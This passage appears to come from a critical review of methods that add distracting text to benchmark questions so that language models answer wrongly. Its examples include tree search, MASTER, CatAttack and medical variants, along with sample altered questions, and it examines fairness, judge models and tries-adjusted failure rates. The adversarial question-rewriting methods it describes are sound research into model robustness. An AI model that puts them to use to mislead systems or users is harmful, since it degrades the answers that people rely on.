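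These rates are not comparable with those of the other methods, because some of the changes seem to alter the correct answer. Question inversion, for example, asks which option is *not* the treatment. A model that repeats its old answer has misread the question rather than been distracted. Question inversion was also the most effective of the six changes, with an average failure rate of 60%. Answer negation appears to have the same problem of altering the correct answer.

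A second test avoids this difficulty. Pan and colleagues took 192 cases from HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. One such criterion is that the answer refers the patient to an emergency department. The program picked a criterion the model had met and tried to make the model violate it, using only narrative distraction, cognitive bait and physiological impossibility. The six best models failed 76% of the tests on average. A physiologically impossible detail may still change what a good answer should contain, so this figure does not measure distraction alone.

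The study's section on bias comes closest to testing misleading context. In its 415 clinical scenarios, a program reads the model's first response, then adds one sentence after the patient's notes. The sentence might, for instance, appeal to an authority or mention a recent case, but the patient's illness stays the same. These sentences shifted the models towards biased recommendations in 81% of cases. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so in only about 24%.

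### How these methods differ from tree search

The methods change different parts of the input and give the writer model different information:

| Method | What changes | What the writer model learns | Maximum tries per question | What the result fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Sentences around the question | Nothing about the target's answers | No fixed number | One question |
| MASTER | Any part of the question | Earlier versions, answers and verdicts | 15 | One question |
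| CatAttack | Text before or after the question | Earlier versions, answers and scores | 20 | Any mathematics problem, for the three selected sentences |
| Medical test (MedQA) | The question, its options or the surrounding text | The whole exchange so far | 5 rounds | One question |

MASTER can cause a failure by changing the question's own wording, unlike tree search and CatAttack. In one example, John spends half an hour a day on each of his ten dogs, so the correct answer is 35 hours a week. In the rewritten version, which contains no distracting facts, he sets aside half an hour daily for "walking and attending to the needs of each dog", and the target model answered 3.5 hours. The model may have lost track of the number of dogs, but the new wording can also mean half an hour for all of them together.

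In MASTER, unlike in tree search, the writer model can read the target's reasoning and find out that a change went too far, as it did with Marie's discount. But the target answers each version only once, so a version that almost worked gets the same result as one that had no effect. Tree search collects five answers per version, so it can distinguish the two. Hou and colleagues also ran MASTER with a single round per stream, which gives the writer model no feedback. Extra rounds broke more questions, but they also gave the writer model more tries, so the gain alone does not show that it learned from its failures.

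Reusable text takes less work to apply but is much weaker. With text tailored to each question, CatAttack made DeepSeek-V3 fail 35% of the questions it had previously solved. The three general sentences caused errors on only a few percent of problems, though they were tested on stronger models.

A rewritten question that breaks one model can also break another. Hou and colleagues report that 73% of the versions that broke DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also broke Llama-3.2-1B, while only 18% transferred in the other direction. They suggest that stronger models expose more fundamental difficulties. A simpler explanation is that Llama-3.2-1B fails on about 55% of GSM8K questions even in their original form. The reported percentages are consistent with counts out of all 185 questions broken for the DeepSeek model, so they apparently include questions that the smaller model already got wrong.

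Their example of transfer also shows that a shared failure may reveal little about its cause. Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price, so he pays $64. The rewritten version adds a $10 vase and an instruction to ignore it. Four models gave four different wrong answers: $12.50, $56, $74 and $80. Only Llama-3-8B, which answered $74, had added the price of the vase. The DeepSeek model, which the search had used to find this version, misread the discount on every second glass, which was already in the original question.

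## Is a question still fair after the distraction is added?

Most of the search methods check that the added text doesn't change the correct answer, but these checks can miss a change. A question can also be unfair even when its correct answer stays the same, because the added text may make the question ambiguous or give a careful reader good reason to choose another option.

### Changed answers, ambiguity and evidence

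A changed answer is the simplest fault, as when Marie's grocery discount in MASTER produced a problem with no whole-number solution.

Ambiguity is harder to spot. In another problem from Hou and colleagues, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The rewritten version asks for their combined weight "if we also account for" training gear that weighs under a pound and "can be ignored". A reader could reasonably add a fraction of a pound or nothing. The target model added half a pound to Alex's weight and left out Grace's, giving 498.5, which is wrong on either reading. So an ambiguous question can still expose a real error, but someone has to compare the model's answer with each reasonable reading.

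Added text can also be evidence for a wrong option. The correct answer stays the same, but a reader who is unsure of it now has a reason to choose differently. How far the reader should move depends on how sure they were before:

$$\frac{P(\text{A} \mid d)}{P(\text{B} \mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} \times \frac{P(d \mid \text{A})}{P(d \mid \text{B})}$$

Here A is the correct option, B is a wrong one, and $d$ is the distraction. Suppose these are the only two options and the reader thinks $d$ is three times as likely to appear if B is right as if A is right. A reader who was 99% sure of A should still be 97% sure. A reader who was 60% sure should drop to 33% and switch to B.

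Huang and colleagues reason that a model has the necessary knowledge if it answers the original question correctly. But a model can choose the right option while giving it only slightly more probability than another, and then changing its answer may be a sensible response to new evidence.

Some added details have none of these faults. In a problem from Hou and colleagues, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour, and the question is how much shorter it will be after four hours. The rewritten version adds that the candle was originally 20 centimetres tall. This doesn't change the answer, 8 centimetres, or support a different one. The target model answered 12, the candle's remaining height.

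### What the writer model has to produce

The writer model in the tree search must make a wrong option seem plausible without contradicting the correct answer. These two demands conflict more than they seem to, because only one option can be correct. A sentence that makes a wrong option more likely must make another option less likely, usually the correct one. The writer model can meet both demands only by hinting weakly or by bringing the wrong option to mind without supporting it.

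The published examples include both fair and unfair questions. One question asks for the most recent US president whom *Time* magazine never chose as Person of the Year. The search added a sentence about leaders with disputed legacies and another about the many influential figures whom the magazine has recognised. Neither sentence affects which presidents the magazine passed over. Claude-3.5-Sonnet correctly answered Gerald Ford before the sentences were added. Afterwards, it listed Ford as the choice for 1974 and concluded that the magazine had chosen every president. The altered question is fair and the new answer is wrong, although one reply is not enough to show that the added text caused the error.

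The question about Congress under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton is less clearly fair. The correct answer is "None of the above", and one wrong option is that Congress asserted its primacy in foreign policy. The search added a statement that Congress often took a more active role in foreign policy during this period. A more active role is not primacy, so the statement does not contradict the correct answer. But it is a historical claim that bears directly on the question, and a reader who believes it has more reason to choose the primacy option, as Qwen2.5-72B did.

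### Coffee and medicine

Another question is "How does drinking coffee affect your growth?" The correct answer is that it does not, and the two wrong options are that coffee will stunt your growth and that it will prevent you from growing taller. Before the question, the search added a statement that, according to some studies, too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so potentially affect growth. After the question, it added a sentence about teenage diet and skeletal development.

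Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the option about not growing taller and cited the sentence on bone density. It rejected the correct answer as "too absolute". This objection has some merit, because the added sentence reports research pointing to a possible effect, and the correct option rules one out. But the model's own choice was just as absolute. The sentence says only that a large amount of caffeine *may* have an effect at a certain age, which doesn't show that coffee *will* stop anyone growing. A careful reader who trusted the sentence would object to all three options.

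The correct answer to "What is the best medicine?" is that it depends on the condition. According to one of the added sentences, the passage of days brings a relief "that no treatment can replicate", which ranks time above medicine. Without the added sentences, the question could be a literal one about treatment or a prompt to complete a proverb, and the options include laughter and family as well as homeopathy. The added sentences about patience and healing favour the proverb, which makes "Time is the best medicine" a natural reply.

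GPT-4o's explanation shows that it treated the item as a reading exercise. It referred repeatedly to "the passage" and chose the option that best matched it. This is defensible, because Huang and colleagues put the added sentences inside the markers that enclose the question, told the model to read the question carefully, and did not label any of the text as background. In an ordinary exam, a passage supplied with a question is there for the candidate to use.

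Huang and colleagues can reply that the modified question keeps all the original words and options, and that the added text doesn't contradict the correct answer. For example, time may well bring relief even though the best medicine depends on the illness. People who ask a chatbot for advice may also mention beliefs that are only partly relevant, and a reliable system should not choose an answer just because it resembles those beliefs.

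The reply is strong for questions of fact, since no remark about famous leaders could change whether *Time* chose Gerald Ford. The reply is weaker when the answer depends on how one interprets the question, as with medicine, or when the added text reports findings on the same subject, as with coffee. A wrong answer in either case shows that hints can sway the model, but not that it cannot tell relevant from irrelevant text.

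### What five students found

Huang and colleagues asked five computer science undergraduates to compare 800 pairs of original and altered questions, 200 from each dataset. For each pair, the students answered yes or no to two questions: whether the two versions meant the same, and whether the answer was still the same. GPT-4o-mini had produced the altered versions, so its own accuracy is the natural comparison:

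| Dataset | Same meaning | Same answer | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy with distractions | Accuracy after correction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93.5% | 98.5% | 78.7% | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| OpenbookQA | 90.5% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 22.8% | 32.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.0% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 94.0% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

The last column shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the most generous allowance for faulty questions. We assume that the model answered every question with a changed meaning incorrectly, and we count all of those answers as right. On CommonsenseQA, this raises the model's accuracy by 13 points, from 22% to 35%, which is still about 51 points below its accuracy on the original questions. The smallest remaining loss is 39 points, on TruthfulQA. With 200 pairs per dataset, the students' figures are uncertain by a few points,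 which is far too little to close these gaps.

Allowing for changed questions matters more for models whose accuracy fell less. On the same TruthfulQA questions, Claude-3.5-Sonnet's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.4%. If it failed on all of the 6% of questions whose meaning had changed, those failures would account for more than half of the drop, while failures on the 1% whose answer had changed would account for only about a tenth.

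The low figures for CommonsenseQA may be due to ambiguity in the original questions. In one question that appears to come from this dataset, James decides to compete, and the task is to say what could happen. The correct option is "might win", but "lose" and "enemies" are also options. GPT-4o-mini first chose correctly, though its response included losing as a possibility. After the search added two sentences on how competition creates rivals, it chose "enemies". All three outcomes could happen, so a little added context is enough to make another option look best.

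TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, has the highest figures in both columns, but the coffee and medicine questions seem to come from it, judging by their subjects and the form of their options. The students' two questions were evidently not designed to catch this kind of unfairness. Someone can agree that the best medicine still depends on the condition and also think that the added text points to time.

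Unlike the models, the students also saw both versions of each question, so they could tell which sentences were new and disregard them. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well people answer the altered questions without seeing the originals. They also do not report how often the students disagreed, or whether the students knew the correct answers. MMLU includes specialised subjects, and a computer science student might easily miss a sentence that changes the answer to a question in law or medicine.

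### Earlier automatic methods

Older methods produced many more faulty questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), a different team from the tree-search researchers, built the robustness benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* from 14 existing attack methods. Most of the automatic ones replaced words, introduced typos or rearranged sentences. The team reports that around 90% of the examples from existing attack algorithms either changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

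Their account of the filtering shows that this figure does not measure how many examples people rejected. A program first removed 60–80% of the examples because they failed to mislead other models or altered too many words. Whether an example misleads other models has no bearing on whether its question is fair. Five crowd workers then judged each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four agreed on an answer and that answer matched the original. Low agreement removed 30–40% of these examples, and a changed answer removed another 20–30%. People therefore rejected about 50–70% of the examples they judged, or roughly 10 to 28 of every 100 that the methods produced.

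A rejection rate of 50–70% is very high, though the first filter may have raised it. If a change alters the correct answer, several models are likely to change their answers together, so the filter would tend to keep such examples.

None of these percentages applies to distractions. Wang and colleagues considered distracting additions valid by definition, so they exempted them from the filtering. That was reasonable for the additions they used, such as random web addresses and the phrase "and true is true", but it would not be for a sentence that a language model has written to favour a wrong option.

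### How people cope with irrelevant details

Research on school arithmetic offers a partial human baseline. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race and 248 drop out, and pupils must work out how many finish. Another version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries. Hickendorff expected the extra number to make the problems harder, especially for younger pupils, but found no difference in performance with and without it in any grade.

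By contrast, *Word problems*, a review of what makes such exercises difficult, reports that extraneous information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number in a problem. This resembles the models' mistakes in GSM-IC and suggests that people also learn to treat everything in an exercise as relevant.

Neither source establishes how well people would answer the questions with distractions found by search. An extra number in a school exercise is irrelevant context, while the tree search produces hints. Hickendorff also used one fixed extra number per problem instead of choosing the most harmful of several. The closest comparison for added text that resembles an answer is still Jia and Liang's 2017 test, in which human readers scored 3.4 points lower when a single decoy sentence was added.

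A proper baseline would give each person only one version of a question. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) describes a suitable design for reworded problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. The study divided 125 problem statements into five packs, spread the variations evenly among them, and gave each pack to a different group of seven students. The same design, with distractions instead of rewordings, would show how often people choose "Time is the best medicine" when they have not seen the shorter question.

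### Language models as judges of meaning

People cannot check every candidate in a large search, so the researchers use a language model as the judge. Huang and colleagues' instructions to the judge call the additions "irrelevant distractions" before asking whether they would alter the answer, which assumes part of what the judge should decide. As printed, the instructions also omit the answer options and the correct answer, so the judge cannot tell that a sentence about bone density favours one option over another. The reply format is also confusing, because the judge must determine whether the additions would alter the answer but reply "Yes" if they would *not*.

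The search magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer model produces 1,000 candidates and 50 of them change the correct answer. The judge rejects 40 of these and approves the other 10, along with all 950 fair candidates. If the target model is marked wrong on 90% of the changed questions but only 10% of the fair ones, the search will report 9 unfair successes and 95 fair ones. Only about 1% of the approved candidates were unfair, but they make up almost 9% of the successes. A test of the judge should therefore use successful candidates rather than a random sample of everything it approved.

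Hou and colleagues tested MASTER's verifier using three annotators with graduate-level education. The annotators examined successful rewrites and decided by majority vote whether each had kept the original meaning and answer and whether the target model's answer was really wrong. Of the successes that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had approved, 147 of 150 (98.00%) were valid, compared with 136 of 150 (90.67%) for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and checked another 120 successes it had approved, of which 117 were valid.

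With 3 invalid cases in 120, the true share of invalid cases could plausibly be as high as 7%. That is far below the failure rates MASTER reports, since its search made most of the target models fail on more than 60% of the questions. This is good evidence that few of the reported failures on the two main mathematics sets come from changed problems.

The researchers did not measure how many valid failures the verifier wrongly rejected. They argue that such mistakes could only make the models look more robust than they are, which is correct for the failure rate.

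The annotators and the verifier could all see the original question and its correct answer. Someone who already knows that John spends half an hour on *each* dog will tend to read the rewritten problem that way and may miss a second meaning. The check also covered only GSM8K and MATH-500. Hou and colleagues report no human check of GPT-5's verdicts on the AIME competition problems, although a subtle change of meaning is harder to detect in a difficult problem than in a simple word problem.

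## Does search beat hand-written distractions once the number of tries is counted?

Huang et al. and Hou et al. both report that their search methods make models fail far more often than simpler methods do. But in both comparisons, the search also gave the model more chances to fail, which raises the failure rate even if the added text is no more distracting.

### One try against many

Huang and colleagues compared tree search with three simpler methods, all carried out by Claude-3.5-Sonnet, on 100 questions from their four datasets. In the first, Claude padded the question with explanations and redundant details. In the second, it wrote a distraction in a single pass, using the same prompt as the tree search. The third was DyVal2, a 2024 framework in which language models turn a test question into a new version, for example by rewording it, adding context or changing the answer options.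 The table gives the accuracy of seven models.

| Model | Original | Padding | One prompted distraction | DyVal2 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 72.7% | 76.0% | 63.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 65.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 65.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 69.7% | 33.4% |
| o1-mini | 86.0% | 69.4% | 77.0% | 69.7% | 37.4% |
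| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 81.8% | 85.0% | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 87.9% | 83.8% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 49.5% |
| Reported average | 84.3% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 69.1% | 32.3% |

Tree search lowered the average by 52 points, compared with 15 for DyVal2, 9 for padding and 7 for the prompted distraction. (The paper gives Claude-3.5-Sonnet's loss under tree search as 49.5 points, but that is the accuracy it had left. Its loss was 38 points.)

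The prompted distraction is the most informative of the three baselines because it was generated with the same instructions as the search. It did no more harm than padding. But the model was tested on only one such distraction per question, while the search tried many and kept the ones that worked.

Repetition could account for much of the difference. The single distraction took GPT-4o-mini from 89 correct answers to 76, so it broke at least 13 of the 89 questions, or about 15%. If every further attempt had the same independent chance of success, six attempts would break 61% of the questions and 15 would break 91%. The tree search broke 59% of a random sample. Real attempts would gain less, because the same few questions tend to fail repeatedly and the search required five wrong answers instead of one. Still, the researchers did not try the obvious baseline of running the prompt many times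 and keeping the worst result. When they tested the value function, the search lost little by ignoring the success rate, which also suggests that repetition accounts for most of the effect.

None of the three baselines is a hand-written test, so these figures cannot support Wang and colleagues' claim in the final version of the tree-search paper that fixed distractions have limited effect on current models. Fixed tests such as the one by Yang and colleagues still cause large drops.

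Hou and colleagues compared their method, MASTER, with existing test collections. GSM-Plus contains eight variations of each GSM8K problem, and GSM-Symbolic generates variations from templates. They kept only the variations with the same answer as the original problem. A model passed a question only if it answered all the remaining variations correctly. They used the same 300 questions per model for GSM-Plus as in MASTER's main test, but only 33 questions were left for GSM-Symbolic. The table shows the share of questions failed.

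| Target model | GSM-Plus | MASTER, same questions | GSM-Symbolic | MASTER, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.7% | 94.0% | 60.6% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.7% | 78.3% | 45.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 64.0% | 45.5% | 72.7% |

MASTER wins every comparison by at least 15 points. But it had up to 15 tries per question, and GSM-Plus had at most eight. If a share $f$ of questions fails within eight tries, and each further try is as likely to succeed as the earlier ones, the share that fails within 15 is

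$$1-(1-f)^{15/8}$$

For the three models in the table, this gives 94%, 77% and 71%, compared with MASTER's 94%, 78% and 64%. The estimate is rough. It would be too low if the filter left fewer than eight variations per question, and too high if failures cluster on the same questions. But it shows that the difference in tries is enough to produce a lead of this size.

### What chance can produce

Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer to 5% of harmless rewordings, independently of one another. The chance that it fails at least one of 15 is

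$$1-(1-0.05)^{15} \approx 54\%$$

A search that stops at the first wrong answer would therefore count more than half of the questions as broken, even though no rewording was more harmful than any other. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the model give the same answer to the same text. Each rewording is a new text and can still cause an error.

Tree search is partly protected against chance successes because it counts a distraction as successful only when all five sampled answers are wrong. If the model errs 30% of the time regardless of the added text, the chance that all five are wrong is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Over 40 candidates, the chance that at least one is counted as successful is about 9%. The next table compares the two rules.

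| Chance that any one answer is wrong | One wrong answer, 15 candidates | Five out of five wrong, 15 candidates | Five out of five wrong, 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 79% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | over 99% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | over 99% | 38% | 72% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates chance successes on questions that the model usually gets right. It is much less effective on questions that the model answers inconsistently, and a search that tries enough candidates will succeed on most of those even if the distracting text has no effect.

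Huang and colleagues would lose this protection if they sampled the five answers at a temperature near zero, which their description leaves open.

The same effect appears in human scores. Most of the drop that Jia and Liang measured in their readers' scores in 2017 came from counting the worst of several results.

### More tries, lower scores

Hou and colleagues measured how MASTER's results depend on its search budget by varying the number of parallel conversations from one to ten and the number of rounds in each from one to five. The largest setting allows 50 tries per question instead of the standard 15.

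| Target model | Questions broken, up to 15 tries | Questions broken, up to 50 tries | Accuracy left, 15 tries | Accuracy left, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 97% | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 88% | 27.5% | 9.2% |

For Llama-3-8B, the accuracy left on GSM8K as a whole is 27.5% or 9.2%, depending only on how long the search ran. (The paper puts the average gain from the larger budget at 11.5 points, but the figures it reports differ by about 21.)

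The gains shrink as the number of tries grows. Adding conversations helped most up to about five, and adding rounds helped most up to three or four. If every try had the same chance of breaking any question, Llama-3-8B's results with 15 tries would predict a failure rate of 97% with 50, but the actual rate was 88%. Some questions are harder to break, and they make up a growing share of those not yet broken.

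Even so, neither model's failure rate had reached a ceiling that could be taken as its true worst case. Comparing two models on such a test requires knowing that both faced the same number of tries, and a number that separates two weak models may be too small to reveal anything about a strong one. The researchers noticed that the extra tries helped more against Llama-3-8B, the more robust of the two models.

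### Asking the same question again

To test whether repeated attempts explain MASTER's results, Hou and colleagues ran a control experiment with two of their target models. They gave each model the unaltered question as many times as MASTER had queried it, at a temperature of 0.6, and counted a failure if any answer was wrong. In a second experiment, they collected five fresh answers to each variant on which MASTER had succeeded.

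| Target model and dataset | Unaltered question, repeated: failed | MASTER: failed | Successful variants: fresh answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 46.5% |

Repeated sampling alone reached 64% to 88% of MASTER's failure rate, and the rewriting added 11 to 26 points. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the failures come mainly from the attack rather than from repeated sampling.

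The control may even have been too lenient on MASTER. MASTER stops at its first success, which took an average of 4.4 queries for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. If the control used the same number of queries as MASTER on each question, it had very few chances to produce a failure on the questions where MASTER succeeded quickly. Repeating every question fifteen times would have produced more failures. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers did this or matched MASTER's query count on each question.

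The two columns of failures are also hard to compare because they come from different settings. The MASTER figures come from the main experiment, which ran the target model at a temperature of 0. At that setting, a model that has solved a question once will nearly always solve it again, so something in the changed text caused MASTER's failures, not the random sampling seen in the control. But an ordinary rewording might have had the same effect. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrases changed the result on up to 23% of questions without any sampling. A control with 15 neutral rewordings per question would test this, but the researchers did not run one.

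Each of these variants had caused an error during the search, but when the models answered them afresh, they were correct between 41% and 54% of the time. Hou and colleagues take the remaining errors as proof that the weaknesses are reproducible, and many of them are. But the headline rates count every successful variant as a certain failure. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, MASTER found a successful variant for 61.7% of the questions, and 45.6% of the fresh answers to those variants were wrong. If the model always answered the other questions correctly, a single fresh answer to each question would be wrong about 28% of the time.

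That 28% still needs to be compared with how often a single fresh answer to the *unaltered* question is wrong, which the paper does not report. Based on the control, that rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if the errors were spread evenly over 15 answers to every question, to 39%, if the same questions failed every time. It is probably near the lower end, because the model had already solved all of these questions once. If so, the rewriting does make the model answer wrongly more often, but by much less than a failure rate of 62% suggests.

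### The same number of attempts

In an appendix, Hou and colleagues repeat their comparison with the fixed collections, giving every method the same number of attempts, and get a different answer.

| Target model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Plus | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.9% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.6% | 84.0% | 61.7% |

GSM-Plus now makes both models fail more often than MASTER does, by 22 points for the DeepSeek model. Llama-3.2-1B's failure rate rose from 78.7% in the earlier comparison to 96.7% on GSM-Plus, and from 60.6% to 90.9% on GSM-Symbolic.

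MASTER still scores slightly higher than GSM-Symbolic, but if that test again used only 33 questions, the lead is about one question for each model. The researchers describe MASTER as consistently better, but 33 questions are too few to show that.

The MASTER paper attributes the strength of GSM-Plus to the people who helped build it and points out that MASTER needs no human help. This is a fair argument about labor, but the body of the paper makes a different claim, that MASTER exposes weaknesses more effectively than both collections.

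The new comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers tested the fixed collections at a temperature of 0.6, while the MASTER column again repeats the results from a temperature of 0. Random sampling therefore produced some failures on the fixed collections but could not produce any for MASTER. GSM-Plus also includes changes other than distractions, so its lead does not show that people write better distracting sentences than a search can find. The appendix does show that MASTER's advantage over GSM-Plus depended on the conditions of the first comparison, since it disappeared when the researchers changed them.

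### Which questions the scores include

MASTER's failure rate covers all the sampled questions that the model originally solved, including those on which the search could not make it fail. The tree-search scores are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues do not state which questions went into the altered test sets.

Their printed algorithm returns only the successful versions. Some questions have several of these, while questions that survived the search have none.

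The scores with and without distractions also appear to have different denominators, which suggests that the altered sets were not simply the original questions with text added. In their largest experiment, the researchers sampled 300 questions from each dataset. An accuracy over 300 questions, rounded to three decimals, must end in 0, 3 or 7. Of the 28 accuracies reported for the original questions (seven models on four datasets), 25 end in one of these digits. Only nine of the 28 accuracies with distractions do, about as many as would be expected if the last digits were random.

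GPT-4o-mini, the target model in this experiment, later scored between 16% and 26% on the altered sets, averaging 21.6%. If the sets contain only successful distractions, the model later answered about a fifth of the questions correctly after failing each one five times in a row. Luck would then have played a moderate part in the selection, much smaller than in MASTER's retest.

The alternative is that the unbroken questions were included. The search broke about 56% of the questions, judging by the portion the researchers set aside to test their filter. To score only 21.6% on all the questions, GPT-4o-mini would have had to get at least half of the unbroken ones wrong. This is possible, since a question counts as unbroken if even one answer in five is right, but it is not very plausible for questions that no hint broke.

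So the sets probably contain only successes, and this changes what the scores mean. The accuracy of 78.7% on the original questions describes a random sample, and the 21.6% describes the part of that sample on which the search worked. An estimate for the whole sample has to put the unbroken questions back. If GPT-4o-mini answers all of those correctly, its accuracy is

$$0.56 \times 0.216 + 0.44 \times 1 \approx 56\%$$

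and its loss is about 23 points, not 57. The true loss lies somewhere between the two figures.

The successes may also include questions that the model already got wrong without the added text. GPT-4o-mini got about 256 of the 1,200 original questions wrong, and the search succeeded on about 670. If the 670 include all 256, the added text caused errors on about 414 of the 944 or so questions that the model had answered correctly, or about 44%.

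### The models that took no part in the search

The best evidence for tree search comes from the models it did not use. The last column of the seven-model comparison matches the scores on distractions found by searching against GPT-4o-mini. The other six models were given these distractions only in the final test, so the search cannot have selected them because of chance errors by those models. Their average accuracy still fell from about 84% to 35%.

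The same is true of the paper's best-known figure, an average loss of about 45 points across seven models and four datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the target throughout. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, the average loss is still 43 points.

Models tend to be unsure of the same questions, so the choice of questions can explain some of this loss, but not all of it. Suppose the final test covered only 59 of the 100 original questions, including every question the six models had got wrong before. Their original accuracy on those 59 would have been about 73%. A fall to 35% would still be a loss of 38 points, provided that each question carried roughly equal weight.

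Including the unbroken questions gives a more cautious comparison with the baselines. If all seven models answered every unbroken question correctly, their average accuracy under tree search would be about 60%, a loss of 24 points. That is still more than the 15 points lost with DyVal2 and the 7 points lost with a single prompted distraction.

The text found by tree search is therefore more harmful than a typical first attempt, even to models that the search never queried. This does not show that the search's *guidance* made the text more harmful. If a writer model had produced as many hints at random and a program had kept the most harmful ones, they might have transferred equally well. The successful distractions can also contain several sentences, and none of the baselines added several hints to one question.

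Selection could also explain why GPT-4o-mini scored 18.5% on distractions it wrote in a search against itself, but 23.5% on those GPT-4o wrote in a search against itself. The search kept the first set because GPT-4o-mini failed on it, and the second because GPT-4o did. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model is more aware of its own weaknesses, but one would expect a difference in this direction even without such awareness.

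### What a fair comparison needs

Four conditions would remove most of these doubts. Every method should have the same number of tries. One of the methods should be an unguided search, in which the same writer model produces the same number of candidates without feedback and the program keeps the most distracting one. The final score should come from new answers rather than those used in the search, and it should cover every question in the original sample, whether or not the search found a distraction that made the model answer incorrectly.

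Success rates need to be measured again on new answers even when a search collects several answers per candidate. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time regardless of the added text, and the program collects five answers for each of 15 candidates. The chance that at least one candidate gets two or more wrong answers out of five is 72%. The program would report a success rate of 60% or less for that candidate, but a new set of answers would give a rate of about 90%.

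The published comparisons meet these conditions only in part:

| Comparison | Equal tries | Unguided search included | Fresh answers | All questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search against three simpler methods | no | no | yes | probably not |
| MASTER against fixed collections, main comparison | no | no | no | yes, among those solved before |
| MASTER against fixed collections, equal attempts | yes | no | no | yes, among those solved before |

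Hou and colleagues varied both the number of conversations and the number of rounds in each. Ten conversations of one round and five conversations of two rounds both allow ten tries, but in the first case the writer model receives no feedback on its attempts. Comparing the two results would therefore measure the value of feedback at an equal budget. The researchers discuss the effects of conversations and rounds separately and do not make this comparison.

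A fuller experiment would also test each question with neutral sentences, to show how many failures any added text produces, and with distractions written by people. All the groups of candidates would go through the same check for answer preservation and have the same length limit, since a method that may add five sentences has an advantage over one that may add only one. The experiment would need only modest compute. MASTER needed between 4 and 12 queries on average to find a failure, or about half a minute to a minute per question on four consumer graphics cards.

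## Can models be prompted or trained to ignore distractions?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant text. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to their usual prompt telling the model to use only information directly relevant to the question and to ignore distracting details. They tested seven models on distractions found by searching against GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average, with changes ranging from −1.3 to +2.6 points. Claude-3.5-Sonnet did slightly worse with the instruction, and GPT-4o-mini gained the most, rising from 18.5% to 21.1%. Even that gain may not come from what the instruction said, because the search had kept distractions that made GPT-4o-mini fail under the usual prompt, and any change to the prompt might have undone a few of those failures.

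In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that a similar instruction did help on GSM-IC. Their models were much older, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the kind of distraction probably matters too. In an arithmetic problem, a model can discard a fact such as somebody's shoe size because the calculation doesn't need it. GSM-IC's distracting sentences also follow fixed templates and always come directly before the question.

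The sentences from the tree search are harder to recognise as irrelevant because they are on the question's subject and favour one of its options. If the question is how coffee affects growth, a statement about caffeine and bone density looks relevant, so a model could keep it while following the instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences. That instruction helps only a model that can already tell which sentences are irrelevant. A stronger test of prompting would warn the model that someone may have added sentences that make a wrong option look plausible.

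Lee and colleagues had little more success with NoisyBench. They tested three open models, each with three kinds of noise, using a prompting method designed to help models find what they need in a large collection of documents. The average score, a harmonic mean, rose in five of the nine cases and fell in four. All but two of the changes were smaller than 7%, and both exceptions involved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its score fell by 27% with random chats and more than doubled, from 6.3 to 14.4, with texts matched to the question. The ordinary average in the second case rose only from 26.8 to 33.2.

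They also tested three methods of "context engineering", in which software refines the prompt, keeps notes or reorganises the context for the model. None helped noticeably. Lee and colleagues point out that these methods also rely on language models, which the noise can mislead, and that the methods sometimes discard information the task needs.

### Training on right and wrong answers

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. For a question $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the training tries to lower the loss

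$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

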